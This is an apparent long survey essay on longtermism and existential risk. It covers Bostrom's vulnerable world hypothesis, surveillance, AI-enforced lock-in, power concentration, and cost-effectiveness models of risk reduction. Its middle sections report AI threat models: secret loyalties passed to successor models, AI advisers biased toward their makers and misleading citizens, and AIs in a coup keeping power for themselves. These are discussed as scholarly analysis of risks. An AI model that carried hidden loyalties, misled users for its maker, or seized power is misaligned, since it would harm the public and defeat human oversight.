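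According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, and countries cannot reliably cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if it harmed them greatly. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is like this, which would mean over 8,000 people today. Even if police stopped 99.9% of them, about eight would remain.

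Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what reliable prevention might involve. Everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones, and AI continuously checks the recordings. If it detects something suspicious, an officer looks at the footage and may question the wearer or send a drone. Bostrom calculated that monitoring everyone would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of the world's income.

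Domestic surveillance would not stop one state from attacking another, however, and some technologies might give a decisive advantage to whoever strikes first. If even one country refused to monitor its citizens, a pandemic that started there could kill billions elsewhere. Bostrom therefore argues that a general defence would require both extremely effective policing and strong global governance.

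He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true and whether such a system would be desirable overall, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and make everyone else blandly conventional. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never allow the experiments that could reveal a better way to live. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is sceptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too much on governance. He made a similar objection to the long reflection, arguing that enforcing restraint worldwide takes something close to a world government.

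Bostrom's hypothesis supports a permanent world state less strongly than it may seem to, because survivors could recover from many of the disasters he counts as devastation. He includes anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity, or the loss of more than half of the world's income for over a decade. If one in ten such disasters ruined the long-run future, a 50% chance of devastation would mean a 5% chance of existential catastrophe, which is only just enough to justify the government in the example. Preventing 1.2 billion deaths would in itself be a very strong reason to accept surveillance, but only for as long as the danger lasted, and better defences might eventually end the danger.

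### Building the system before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that states would have time to wait for a clear threat before acting, even though waiting would help them avoid unnecessary surveillance. A laboratory might publish a result one week, and a blogger might explain the next week how anybody could use it to commit mass murder. States would have days or hours to respond, but a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. Agreement between countries can take even longer. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet they achieved only limited disarmament after decades of effort.

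States could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later ruler would only have to switch it on. He suggests "structured transparency" as a partial remedy. Several independent parties would have to approve each use of the system, and officials would see only the information they needed. He also argues that building the system carefully in calm times might make tyranny less likely, because states would not need to build a cruder one in a crisis. That could be true, but a government planning to misuse the system could make the same argument.

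### How rule could become permanent

Governments might accept surveillance more readily if they could be sure of ending it later. But AI could remove many of the things that have ended regimes in the past. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explain how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can, might enforce a constitution indefinitely. Forethought sets out the steps for a dominant world power:

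1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and gives it the goal of enforcing it.
2. It puts the AGI in charge of the country, or builds all police and military robots to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that don't.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single attack can destroy them all.
4. As the enforcing AIs learn and change, it reloads the original AGI to check that they still have their original goals.

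MacAskill compares this to the Supreme Court being able to summon the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military AIs would obey it. The scheme requires developers to give an AI exactly the goal they intend, which they cannot yet do reliably. The copies would also preserve any mistake developers made in the original.

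Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Or a regime might design its citizens, most of whom would probably be AIs, to approve of it. It could then do without surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. These citizens might sincerely report being satisfied with their government, so a survey of flourishing might not detect the problem.

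Rule could become permanent even without a single world government if territory in space is easy to defend. An attacker would have to cross enormous distances and hit precise targets, while defenders could put up clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. The first division of the stars might therefore last indefinitely. If the rule were "finders keepers", the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would keep nearly everything, and an auction would favour whoever was richest. The division could also happen quickly. Forethought estimates that the Sun produces enough energy in minutes or hours to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies.

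A reader commenting on *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a post about MacAskill's essay, objects that star systems could not communicate often enough to stay alike. This is a good objection to the idea of one culture spanning the galaxy, but a weaker one to the idea that early choices last, because a settlement with its own copy of the original AGI could check its goals without contacting anyone.

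### Do political changes wash out?

Sceptics argue that all political changes eventually fade, and many historical examples support them. The Khmer Rouge governed Cambodia for less than four years, the Nazis governed Germany for twelve, the Soviet Union lasted 69, and China's last imperial dynasty lasted 268. China selected officials by examination for about 1,300 years, with interruptions, but that is less than 1/700,000 of the billion years the Earth may stay habitable. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about a one in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime could have only about a one in 1.4 million chance of falling each year.

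The destruction of a way of life can outlast the regime that caused it. The crusade that Pope Innocent III launched against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people between 1209 and 1229. Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350, and it has not returned even though the papacy has since lost its medieval power.

MacAskill replies that past instability is a poor guide to the future if its causes are about to end. A roulette ball similarly moves unpredictably before it settles in a slot. Societies have changed because rulers died, children rejected their parents' values, inventions upset the balance of power and foreigners invaded. Immortality, successors designed to share their predecessors' values, running out of things to invent and a single dominant power could each remove one of these causes.

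He looks for events that could have gone differently, whose effects last for much of civilisation's existence, and which make the distant future predictably better or worse. This does not require any institution to last unchanged. A regime that fell after 500 years could meet the standard if it had already decided who owned the stars. He suggests that even the American founders might have had such an effect, if their country's constitution shapes the institutions that AGI later enforces.

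Forethought estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future, meaning how widely the possible outcomes are spread, will fall by about a third this century. MacAskill therefore thinks a good deal about the future will be settled by then, though not most of it. He attributes most of the fall in variance to causes other than human extinction or AI taking control from humans. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. These are personal judgements about technologies that do not exist yet, so they are better evidence of what the writers believe than of how likely lock-in is. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, an outside assessment, found his arguments "surprisingly robust", but thought many of the measures he proposes might have no effect or an unintended one.

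The sceptical view also creates a problem for people who use it to defend work on existential risk. If only the end of civilisation has lasting effects, the long-run priority should be to keep some civilisation going, whoever runs it. An AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so preventing an AI takeover would no longer be a long-run priority. Anyone who thinks such a takeover would make the distant future worse already believes that who holds power can have permanent effects, so they would need a special reason to deny that a human dictatorship could have them too.

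### How a few people could take control

Rulers have always depended on large numbers of people who could refuse to cooperate. The Manhattan Project, for example, employed 130,000 people at its peak. In *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Hadshar (2025) argues that large AI workforces could remove this check on rulers. A government that didn't need human soldiers or workers would have little to fear from mutinies or strikes.

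Military AI could make a coup possible in several ways. A head of state might have the systems trained to obey them personally instead of the law. Developers might build in secret loyalties, which AIs could pass on to later models they helped create. Or an attacker who is much better at hacking than others might take over many military systems at once. A coup might not need many machines, since a few battalions have sometimes seized power by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene. *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about this danger.

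Power could also concentrate without a coup. If AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have less financial reason to keep citizens healthy and content. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might grow until it was richer than everyone else combined. The people losing power might not notice, especially if they relied on advice from AIs biased towards the companies that made them.

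The profile illustrates this with a fictional American company, Apex. The government merges all the country's AI development into one project because it fears China, and Apex supplies the project's security systems and advisers. When the president tries to block a merger that would benefit Apex, the project's economic models predict disaster and the attempt fails. When citizens ask their own AI advisers about the merger, the advisers tell them it is in the national interest.

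In an interview with Qureshi for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar describes a future in which Americans still vote and elect whoever offers them the most material benefits. In this future, voters are getting richer and have no reason to complain, while a handful of people decide foreign policy and investment. Hadshar doubts that checks and balances that evolved over centuries for humans will work at the speed of AI.

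The profile gives no probability for extreme concentration of power, saying only that it is high enough to be very concerning. It cites a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do all human tasks by 2047, and a 50% chance that it could automate all occupations by 2116. The questions are similar enough that the 69-year gap is a reason not to put much weight on either date. Some factors also work against concentration. Competitors might catch up quickly, people who hold power today will resist losing it, and a would-be dictator might not trust the AIs needed for a coup.

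Concentrated power could make extinction less likely in some ways. A sole AI developer would have no rivals to race against, and fewer people would have access to tools for making bioweapons. If one country held all the power, great-power war would end. But this argument has the same weakness as the one for world government, because it leaves out how power becomes concentrated. States that feared permanent defeat might take much greater risks to avoid it. According to a comment on the coup report, anyone attempting an AI coup would also have to trust AIs to seize power, with few humans available to control them. If the AIs had goals of their own, they could keep that power for themselves.

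### Sharing control

Requiring several parties to approve each use of a surveillance system, as Bostrom proposes, would make abuse harder, but it might also block a search that would have stopped an attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each official approves 95% of justified requests and 10% of abusive ones, and that officials decide independently.

| Who has to approve | Justified requests approved | Abusive requests approved |
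|---|---|---|
| One official | 95% | 10% |
| At least three of five officials | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| All five officials | 77% | 0.001% |

Requiring unanimity almost eliminates abuse but blocks nearly a quarter of justified requests, which could be fatal if one of them concerned a weapon that could kill everyone. A majority of five does better than a single official on both counts, but this depends on the five deciding independently. If they all relied on the same AI adviser, as in the Apex story, they might vote the same way every time, and a majority vote would work no better than one official. Collecting votes also takes time, so a system meant to stop attacks within hours would need to let one official act immediately and have the others review the decision soon afterwards.

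80,000 Hours suggests other ways to distribute power, such as building data centres in more democracies and giving legislators and auditors access to the best AI. But if five countries each have a dangerous system, there are five that thieves could steal or rulers could misuse, rather than the one there would be if five officials shared control of a single system. The profile recommends sharing capabilities widely only when it is safe, and otherwise only with trusted institutions. It also warns that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it easier for officials to seize power. Audits for secret loyalties look like a better starting point, because they make it harder for either humans or AIs to tamper with a system's goals.

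### Making powers expire

*Beyond Existential Risk* proposes that major international laws lapse unless governments explicitly reauthorise them. In its example, a world government that had to seek a new mandate every ten years would be much less worrying than a permanent one, provided it would actually give up power if it lost.

Past expiry clauses have had mixed results. The US Congress passed a law in 2001 that made it easier for investigators to obtain business records, renewed it several times, and let it lapse in 2020. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament, was due to expire after four years. By the time it came up for renewal, the Nazis had banned all other parties, and their parliament extended it. An expiry date works only if somebody can still enforce it, so the body that decides on renewal should not depend on the government for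 its security, information or AI.

Expiry can also end protection that people still need. The New START treaty limited American and Russian nuclear weapons but allowed only one extension, and it ran out in February 2026. If a ban on engineered pathogens had to be renewed every ten years, with a 95% chance each time, it would have about a 60% chance of surviving ten votes. It would be safer to keep the ban in force until governments repeal it, and put the expiry date on the special powers that police use to enforce it. If those powers lapsed while the danger remained, the ban would be harder to enforce, but making the pathogens would still be illegal.

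### Postponing claims in space

A temporary ban on acquiring territory in space would stop whoever leads in AI from dividing up the stars before others could object. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 already prohibits countries from claiming territory in space, but a country can withdraw with a year's notice, and since 2015 the United States has let its companies own what they mine there.

A ban on settling space as well as owning it could increase the risk of extinction by keeping everyone on Earth, where a single disaster could kill them all. Since 1961, the Antarctic Treaty has frozen territorial claims while letting countries run research stations. A similar agreement could allow self-sufficient bases on the Moon or Mars without giving anyone permanent ownership of them. Settlers might still declare independence, but people on Earth could reach and negotiate with them.

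A ban on missions to other stars would be much harder to enforce. Nobody could catch a spacecraft that had already left at close to the speed of light, so one undetected launch might give its owner a permanent claim. Preventing every launch could require worldwide inspections and an authority willing to use force, which would create some of the power that the ban is meant to keep from becoming permanent. Enforcement might even start a war. The ban would be easier to maintain if countries agreed on it before any of them could launch, and if each expected a fair share afterwards.

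### Narrower protection

Governments can reduce some risks without watching everybody. Bostrom suggests starting with the areas that seem most likely to produce technologies that could destroy civilization. A few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that individuals would not need their own synthesis machines. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens could run background checks on staff, and governments could fund better air filters and disease monitoring.

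If such measures removed four-fifths of the 1% extinction risk and made the future 0.1% less valuable, they would be worth 0.998 × 0.999, or about 0.997, compared with 0.99 for doing nothing and 0.95 for the world government. These figures are invented, but the narrower measures would remain the best choice even if they removed only a fifth of the risk. But they would do little against a weapon that anyone could make from common household materials. Bostrom warns that partial protection may also be temporary, so governments that start with it would still have to decide how much surveillance to prepare in case it fails.

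## How much weight do people alive now carry?

If the foundation gave its entire $100 million to the health charity, it would save about 20,000 lives, at roughly $5,000 each. Longtermists argue that the security group could do vastly more good with the same money. Some critics accept the longtermists' way of counting but dispute their numbers. Others think we owe people alive now something that no number of future people can outweigh.

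### The argument for the far future

Greaves and MacAskill defend a precise version of strong longtermism in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021). It concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend its resources. They claim that in these decisions, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. This claim is about which outcomes are better, and it leaves open whether anyone has a duty to bring them about.

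Greaves and MacAskill treat the good done by malaria nets as roughly the most that money can do in the near future. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) reports that the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that nets could save a life for $5,000. The preprint *Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) cites a 2024 GiveWell figure of about $100 per extra year of life. The two figures agree if saving a life adds fifty years to it.

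Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is that 10²⁴ people are still to come. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of their paper gives the example of spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems, which they think would lower the risk of extinction over the next century by about 1 in 2.2 million. That works out at about 200 million future lives for every $100, compared with 0.025 lives saved by spending the same amount on malaria nets.

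The comparison depends on the estimate of 10²⁴ future people. If there will be only 10¹⁴ (100 trillion), Greaves and MacAskill's most restricted estimate, the healthcare programme would save about 0.018 lives per $100, slightly fewer than the nets. The two would save the same number of lives per $100 if there will be about 140 trillion future people.

### Why constant danger makes the future smaller

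The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that we can multiply a small reduction in risk by such a large population. In *High risk, low reward*, he starts from a simple model of Ord's. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries. If it is 0.1%, the future is worth 999.

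Suppose we can remove a tenth of this century's risk, cutting it from 20% to 18%, without changing the risk in later centuries. Surviving this century is worth 5*v*, counting the century itself and, on average, four more. Raising the chance of survival by two percentage points is therefore worth 0.1*v*. If the risk started at 2%, surviving would be worth 50*v*, but removing a tenth of the risk would raise the chance of survival by only 0.2 percentage points, so the gain would again be 0.1*v*. In general, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *fv*, however high or low the risk is, so even removing all of it gains only the value of one century.

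This greatly changes the foundation's choice. On Bostrom's cautious estimate, spending $100 million to lower the risk of catastrophe by one in a hundred million would save future lives at a dollar each. But if the risk is 20% in every century, surviving this one gains only five more centuries on average, or five billion lives at his assumed population of a billion. The grant would then save 50 lives, at $2 million each, and the health charity would save 400 times as many. The security group would save more lives than the charity only if the risk is below about 1 in 2,000 a century.

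Many longtermists think the risk is far higher than that. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference gave a median estimate of 19% for extinction. In this model, these higher estimates aren't a reason to spend more on safety, because they don't change the value of removing a given fraction of the risk and they lower the value of removing a given number of percentage points.

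Later centuries might be better or more populous than this one. Counting this century as the first, Thorstad considers one future in which the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, and another in which it is worth a hundred times as much. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century | Every century worth the same | Value grows in proportion to time | Value grows with the square of time |
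|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |

Growth adds the most value when the risk of catastrophe is low, because a civilisation in constant danger is unlikely to reach the best centuries. Lasting protection wouldn't help such a civilisation much. If the risk started at 20%, cutting it by a tenth in every future century would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

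### Will the danger pass?

Longtermists can reply that the risk will not stay at 20%. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", when they have the power to destroy themselves but have not yet learned to control it. Those that survive it could be safe for a very long time. The next table again gives the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk, assuming a 20% risk in each century of the dangerous period and a permanently lower risk afterwards.

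| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk of 1% a century | Later risk of 0.1% a century | Later risk of one in a million a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| This century only | 2*v* | 20*v* | 20,000*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.9*v* | 8*v* | 8,200*v* |
| 10 centuries | 0.4*v* | 2.8*v* | 2,700*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.1*v* | 0.4*v* | 290*v* |

If the danger ends this century and the later risk is one in a million, the foundation's grant is worth ten million lives, at $10 each. So the reply works only if the risk falls soon and by a lot. If the danger lasts for twenty centuries and the later risk is 1%, the grant is worth almost the same as if the risk never fell.

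Thorstad thinks this hypothesis is not well supported. One argument for it is that richer societies care more about safety and can spend more on it. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) describes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster growth can therefore make humanity safer by shortening the dangerous period. But wealth does not make rival countries cooperate, and further research may produce new weapons as well as new defences. Very capable AI might manage all the other dangers, but it is also one of the main reasons to expect high risk now.

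Forecasts slightly support the idea that risk will fall. In a tournament that Clancy analyses, biosecurity experts' answers implied that the annual chance of an engineered pandemic killing over 1% of humanity would be 0.35% between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.05% later in the century. But there were only 14 of these experts, and a fall by a factor of seven is far smaller than the longtermist needs. The risk would have to fall by a factor of 200,000, from 20% a century to one in a million, and stay there.

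In Thorstad's models, getting through one more dangerous century achieves little if our descendants are just as likely to die in the next, so he describes existential risk as a problem of coordination between generations. A treaty or technology that ended the danger would therefore be worth far more than one that only postponed the catastrophe.

### Three alleged errors

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad objects to how longtermists have calculated particular benefits. He argues that they confuse the risk in one century with the risk over all centuries, ignore other dangers, and neglect how populations change.

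Bostrom's change of one in a hundred million is an example of the first. To have even that chance of surviving for the billion years he assumes, humanity would have to keep the risk below about two in a million in each of ten million centuries. We may be able to make this century safer, but we have little control over distant ones. Bostrom's calculation is correct if later generations remove the remaining risk themselves, but that means assuming that the time of perils will end.

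Thorstad illustrates the second error with the same $250 billion healthcare programme that Greaves and MacAskill use. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who first analysed it in 2017, assumed that it would remove 1% of the risk of a biological catastrophe, and that without such a catastrophe ten billion people would be alive on Earth at any time for a million years. They did not allow for the chance that something else might kill everyone first. The table shows how including that chance changes the middle of their three sets of estimates.

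| Assumptions | Cost per year of life |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | $18–50 |
| Total extinction risk is 20% a century | $7,100–20,000 |
| Total risk is 20%, and the programme makes only this century safer | $35,000–100,000 |
| Total risk is 1%, and the programme makes only this century safer | $1,800–5,000 |

The original calculation is the only one in which the programme beats a health charity that provides a year of life for $100. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's highest estimates of the biological risk are 0.5% to 2% a century. Even at those levels, the programme costs $250–1,000 per year of life if the total risk is 20% and only this century becomes safer. These results are a serious problem for this programme, but a cheaper project aimed at the worst pathogens could do much better.

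The third alleged error is to assume that the population will stay large. Thorstad says that standard demographic models give a significant chance that it will fall well below a billion. According to *Axiological Cluelessness*, long-term projections by the economists Michael Geruso and Dean Spears imply so few future people that the far future could not be worth even 10¹⁴ good lives. Digital minds could reverse this conclusion, since people could copy them as fast as they could build computers. The value of the far future therefore depends heavily on whether such minds are possible and whether their welfare counts.

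### What if we cannot tell whether the future is good?

*Axiological Cluelessness* questions whether the future will be good. Expert forecasts of politics and economics are little better than guesses beyond five or ten years, yet longtermists assume that lives will be good on average for between 100 million and 10 billion years.

Under what the author calls strong axiological cluelessness, we know so little that for every possible utopia there is an equally plausible dystopia. These cancel out, so the far future has an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction would still save everyone alive today, which the author counts as eight billion people with fifty years left each. That is 4 × 10¹¹ years of life, compared with the 10¹⁶ in Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation. Each year of life would therefore cost 25,000 times as much to save. The middle estimates would rise from $18–50 to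 between $450,000 and $1.25 million, far more than the health charities spend per year of life.

The calculation assumes that only welfare matters, that we should maximise expected value, and that the lives of people now alive are good. It ignores effects on animals. Its most doubtful assumption is that good futures are exactly as likely as bad ones. We cannot predict how people will live in a million years, but they will probably prefer happiness to misery and try to live accordingly. The author replies that this may not protect animals or digital minds, and that evolution can favour unpleasant feelings. Those are good reasons for doubt, but they don't make the odds exactly even.

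The author calculates that preventing a biological catastrophe may again beat the health charities if we are 50.1% confident that the future will be good. This threshold looks too low for a future of 10¹⁶ years of life. If those years will be either all good or all bad, a 50.1% chance that they are good gives an expected surplus of only 0.2% of them, so the middle estimates come to $9,000–25,000 per year of life. To get below $100, we would have to be 59% to 75% confident, depending on the estimate. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives, however, we need to be only very slightly more than 50% confident.

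Greaves and MacAskill point out that the case for work on AI alignment does not depend on the future being good, since an AI that took control might keep civilisation going anyway. Someone who has no idea whether survival is good can still support this work, provided they can tell which goals are worse.

### Reasons that do not depend on totals

So far, both sides have counted a life saved now and a life made possible later in the same way. Many people think this leaves out what we owe to particular people. If a mining company has poisoned a village's water, it owes the villagers clean water, even if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Rich countries may owe similar debts to countries they colonised. Nobody owes a debt of this kind to people who may live in a million years. Many philosophers also think we may give extra weight to our own families and projects, which limits how much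 we can be morally required to do for any distant stranger.

Thorstad lists such considerations but warns that most of them are hard to defend if the longtermists' figures are right. He cites an estimate by Greaves and MacAskill that early efforts to detect asteroids saved future lives for fourteen cents each. Someone who thinks our duties to the living are a thousand times as strong should still prefer saving a future life for fourteen cents to saving a present one for $5,000. But if saving a future life costs $1,000, they should choose the present life even if they think duties to the living are only slightly more than five times as strong. Disputes about the figures therefore matter even to people who don't judge by cost-effectiveness alone.

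On one person-affecting view, merely possible people have no claim on us, so it makes no difference whether a trillion or 10²⁴ of them fail to exist. *Paper summary*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Greaves and MacAskill's argument, accepts that extinction would not be so bad on such a view.

A very strict version of this view says that we may ignore anyone whose existence depends on our choices. Most of what we do affects who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations almost everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed if we had acted differently. The strict version therefore gives us hardly any reason to leave those generations a decent world, a conclusion few people would accept. A more moderate version says that we need not create happy people but should make life better for whoever does exist. Someone who holds it can put little value on extending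 humanity's future and still care a lot about preventing a permanent tyranny.

Preventing extinction would also save the people alive today. If extinction would kill eight billion people, a $1 billion project that lowers the chance of it happening soon by 1 in 40,000 matches the health charity's $5,000 a life. The $250 billion healthcare programme would cost about $69 million per life saved, counting only people alive now and ignoring the ordinary illness it would prevent. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* is much more optimistic about other projects. It gives rough estimates of $375 a life for preventing AI catastrophes and $1,000 for biological ones, and concludes that work on existential risk is about as cost-effective as work with near-term benefits.

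These estimates differ by a factor of more than 100,000, mostly because people disagree about how much risk a dollar can remove. If the optimists are right, concern for people alive now could by itself justify a good deal of work on survival, but not the overwhelming priority that strong longtermists give it.

### What a pause in science would cost

Caution can also harm the living by delaying things that would help them. Clancy asks what would happen if all science stopped for a year. People would later be poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but the pause would also delay by a year the technology that lets small groups engineer deadly viruses.

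In the simplest version of his model, a parent wants the best for a child and a future grandchild. The dangerous technology arrives when the child is born and adds a risk *d* of dying in each year after that. A year of science exposes the child to one more dangerous year, and if the child dies the grandchild never lives, so the expected loss is 2*d* lifetimes. In return, the grandchild's lifetime welfare rises by about 0.13% through higher income and 0.26% through better health, for a total of 0.39%. The parent should want the pause only if 2*d* is more than 0.39%, which means a yearly risk above roughly 0.2%.

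Clancy's fuller model gives a threshold of about 0.15%. The forecasts he uses are much lower, at 0.04% a year from biosecurity experts and 0.002% from superforecasters, who have done unusually well at shorter-term predictions. If these viruses could kill many people but not end civilisation, the pause would do more harm than good.

Including the risk of extinction can reverse this, depending on which forecasters are right. Clancy measures the value of the long-run future in years of the world's present welfare. On the experts' figures, the pause is worthwhile if the long-run future is worth more than about 95 to 470 such years. On the superforecasters' figures, that future has to be worth at least 19,000 years, or 91,000 in one version of the model. Clancy is inclined to trust the superforecasters more.

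Today's adults have little to gain from new scientific research. Clancy estimates that research takes 74 years to improve the average person's life, with 20 years for discoveries to become technologies in the leading countries and 54 for those technologies to spread around the world. Someone who is thirty today would be 104 by then. A one-year pause in research would therefore mostly harm people who are now children or not yet born, while today's adults would get an extra year of safety. If AI shortens the time between a discovery and a treatment, today's adults would lose more from a pause.

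### How much risk is faster growth worth?

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) study a faster-moving case. In their model, AI takes over all economically valuable work and the decisions that go with it. If the AI's goals match human interests, consumption grows by 30% a year; if they don't, everyone dies at once. Without such AI, consumption grows by 1.75% a year without this risk. They ask how high the chance of extinction must be for a planner who wants the best for society to refuse the AI.

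The answer depends mainly on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people consume more, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. If the coefficient is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, so welfare can rise without limit. Above 1, there is a limit to how good consumption can make a life. Growiec and Prettner think the evidence favours a coefficient above 1. The middle column of the table gives their results with future welfare discounted at 3% a year.

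| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable chance of extinction | The same, if consumption starts at 20 times the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 72% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 14% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 2.7% |

The right-hand column applies their formulas with a lower level of present consumption. In the model, life has no value at a minimum level of consumption. The published results fit a present level about 47,000 times that minimum, where people with a coefficient above 1 are already almost at the maximum well-being the model allows and have hardly anything to gain from growth. The right-hand column instead uses twenty times the minimum, which is closer to the gap between the world's average income and extreme poverty. With this change, a planner whose coefficient is 1.5 would accept fifty times as much risk.

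Growiec and Prettner's conclusion that the world should spend much more on making AI safe still holds after the change, because a planner who would tolerate a 14% chance of extinction would still pay a great deal to avoid it. The estimates that only very small risks are tolerable are much less reliable. The model also starts from an average and treats everyone as having the same consumption, so it hides that someone living near the minimum gains far more from growth than someone who is already comfortable.

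### Timing superintelligence for people alive today

Growiec and Prettner's model includes higher consumption but not longer life. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers longer life and deliberately counts only people who already exist. He had argued in *Astronomical Waste* that a utilitarian who counts future people should accept enormous delays for the sake of safety, but counting only the living leads to almost the opposite conclusion.

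About 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom supposes that people now have forty years left on average, and that a well-behaved superintelligence would develop medicine that kept everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old. At the death rate of healthy young adults, they would live another 1,400 years on average. Compared with never building superintelligence, launching it at once raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about forty years. If superintelligence would add only twenty years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

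The 97% assumes that a 1,400-year life is 35 times as good as a forty-year one. Someone who thinks it only twice as good should accept a risk of at most 50%. Bostrom treats the 97% as a first step, since in practice people can also wait while researchers make the technology safer. Each year of waiting lowers the risk of the launch, but some people die who might have lived for centuries. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. If the initial risk is *p* and shrinks at a continuous rate *s*, the best time to wait is

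(1/*s*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *s*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, people should launch at once. The table shows the results with Bostrom's death rates of 1 in 40 before the launch and 1 in 1,400 after it.

| Initial chance that everyone dies | Safety work removes 1% of the risk each year | 10% each year | 50% each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 7 months |
| 20% | No wait | 8 months | 2.6 years |
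| 50% | No wait | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

The best wait is longest when safety work progresses at a moderate pace, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress usually makes it pointless. Even after the best wait, the launch can be very dangerous. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, an initial risk of 50% is still nearly 19% at the recommended time.

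These short waits depend on a questionable simplification. To give people an average of forty more years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of them die every year. But 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the world's population each year, because most people are young and will die later. So about a third as many people would die during a wait of a few years as in Bostrom's model. With a more realistic death rate, the best wait rises from eight months to around ten years if the initial risk is 20% and shrinks by 10% a year.

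In Bostrom's analysis, the best wait before launch is longer if people care less about the distant future or gain less from each additional year of life, and shorter if life after the launch would also be much better. He expects safety research to progress fastest just after researchers have a system they can test, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before wide use. He also argues that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose or less time to wait. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore mean accepting more risk.

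In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls this kind of argument for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances. On the forum LessWrong, a critic of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objects that its calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and is almost irrelevant to policy. The reply is that concern for existing people may be one component of a fuller moral view, and that it is worth knowing what that concern implies. This is fair, but existing people also want things that Bostrom's calculation leaves out. Many want their grandchildren to have children, or humanity to continue after they die, and would not accept a large risk of extinction in exchange for a longer life. Bostrom does discuss concern for relatives, but he thinks love for the young and love for the old may roughly cancel out.

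Bostrom tolerates far more risk than Growiec and Prettner mainly because he counts only the loss to people now alive. In his model, they will all die within decades anyway, so extinction takes about forty years of life from each of them. In Growiec and Prettner's model, society continues indefinitely without advanced AI, so extinction also takes away the welfare of later generations. At their discount rate of 3%, everything more than forty years away has only 30% of the total weight, but when the benefits of growth have a ceiling, even that 30% makes gambling on advanced AI less attractive.

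Better medicine can make caution about AI easier for people alive now to accept. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. It might then make sense to wait fifty years for safer AI, since most people now alive could still expect to benefit. The fifty-year wait would involve no more deaths than a wait of under ten years does now. Research on ageing could therefore help people now and also give researchers more time to make AI safe.

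### Does relief help people explore?

Helping people now may also help the search for better ways of living. Mill wanted people to try different lives, but experimenting is much riskier for someone without savings. A farmer whose family eats what it grows cannot easily spend a year on a new crop, let alone join a commune that might fail. A teenager who has to earn money at fourteen has little chance to find out whether they would prefer to study, make music or live somewhere else. Someone with stored food and access to a doctor can try something new and go back if they dislike it.

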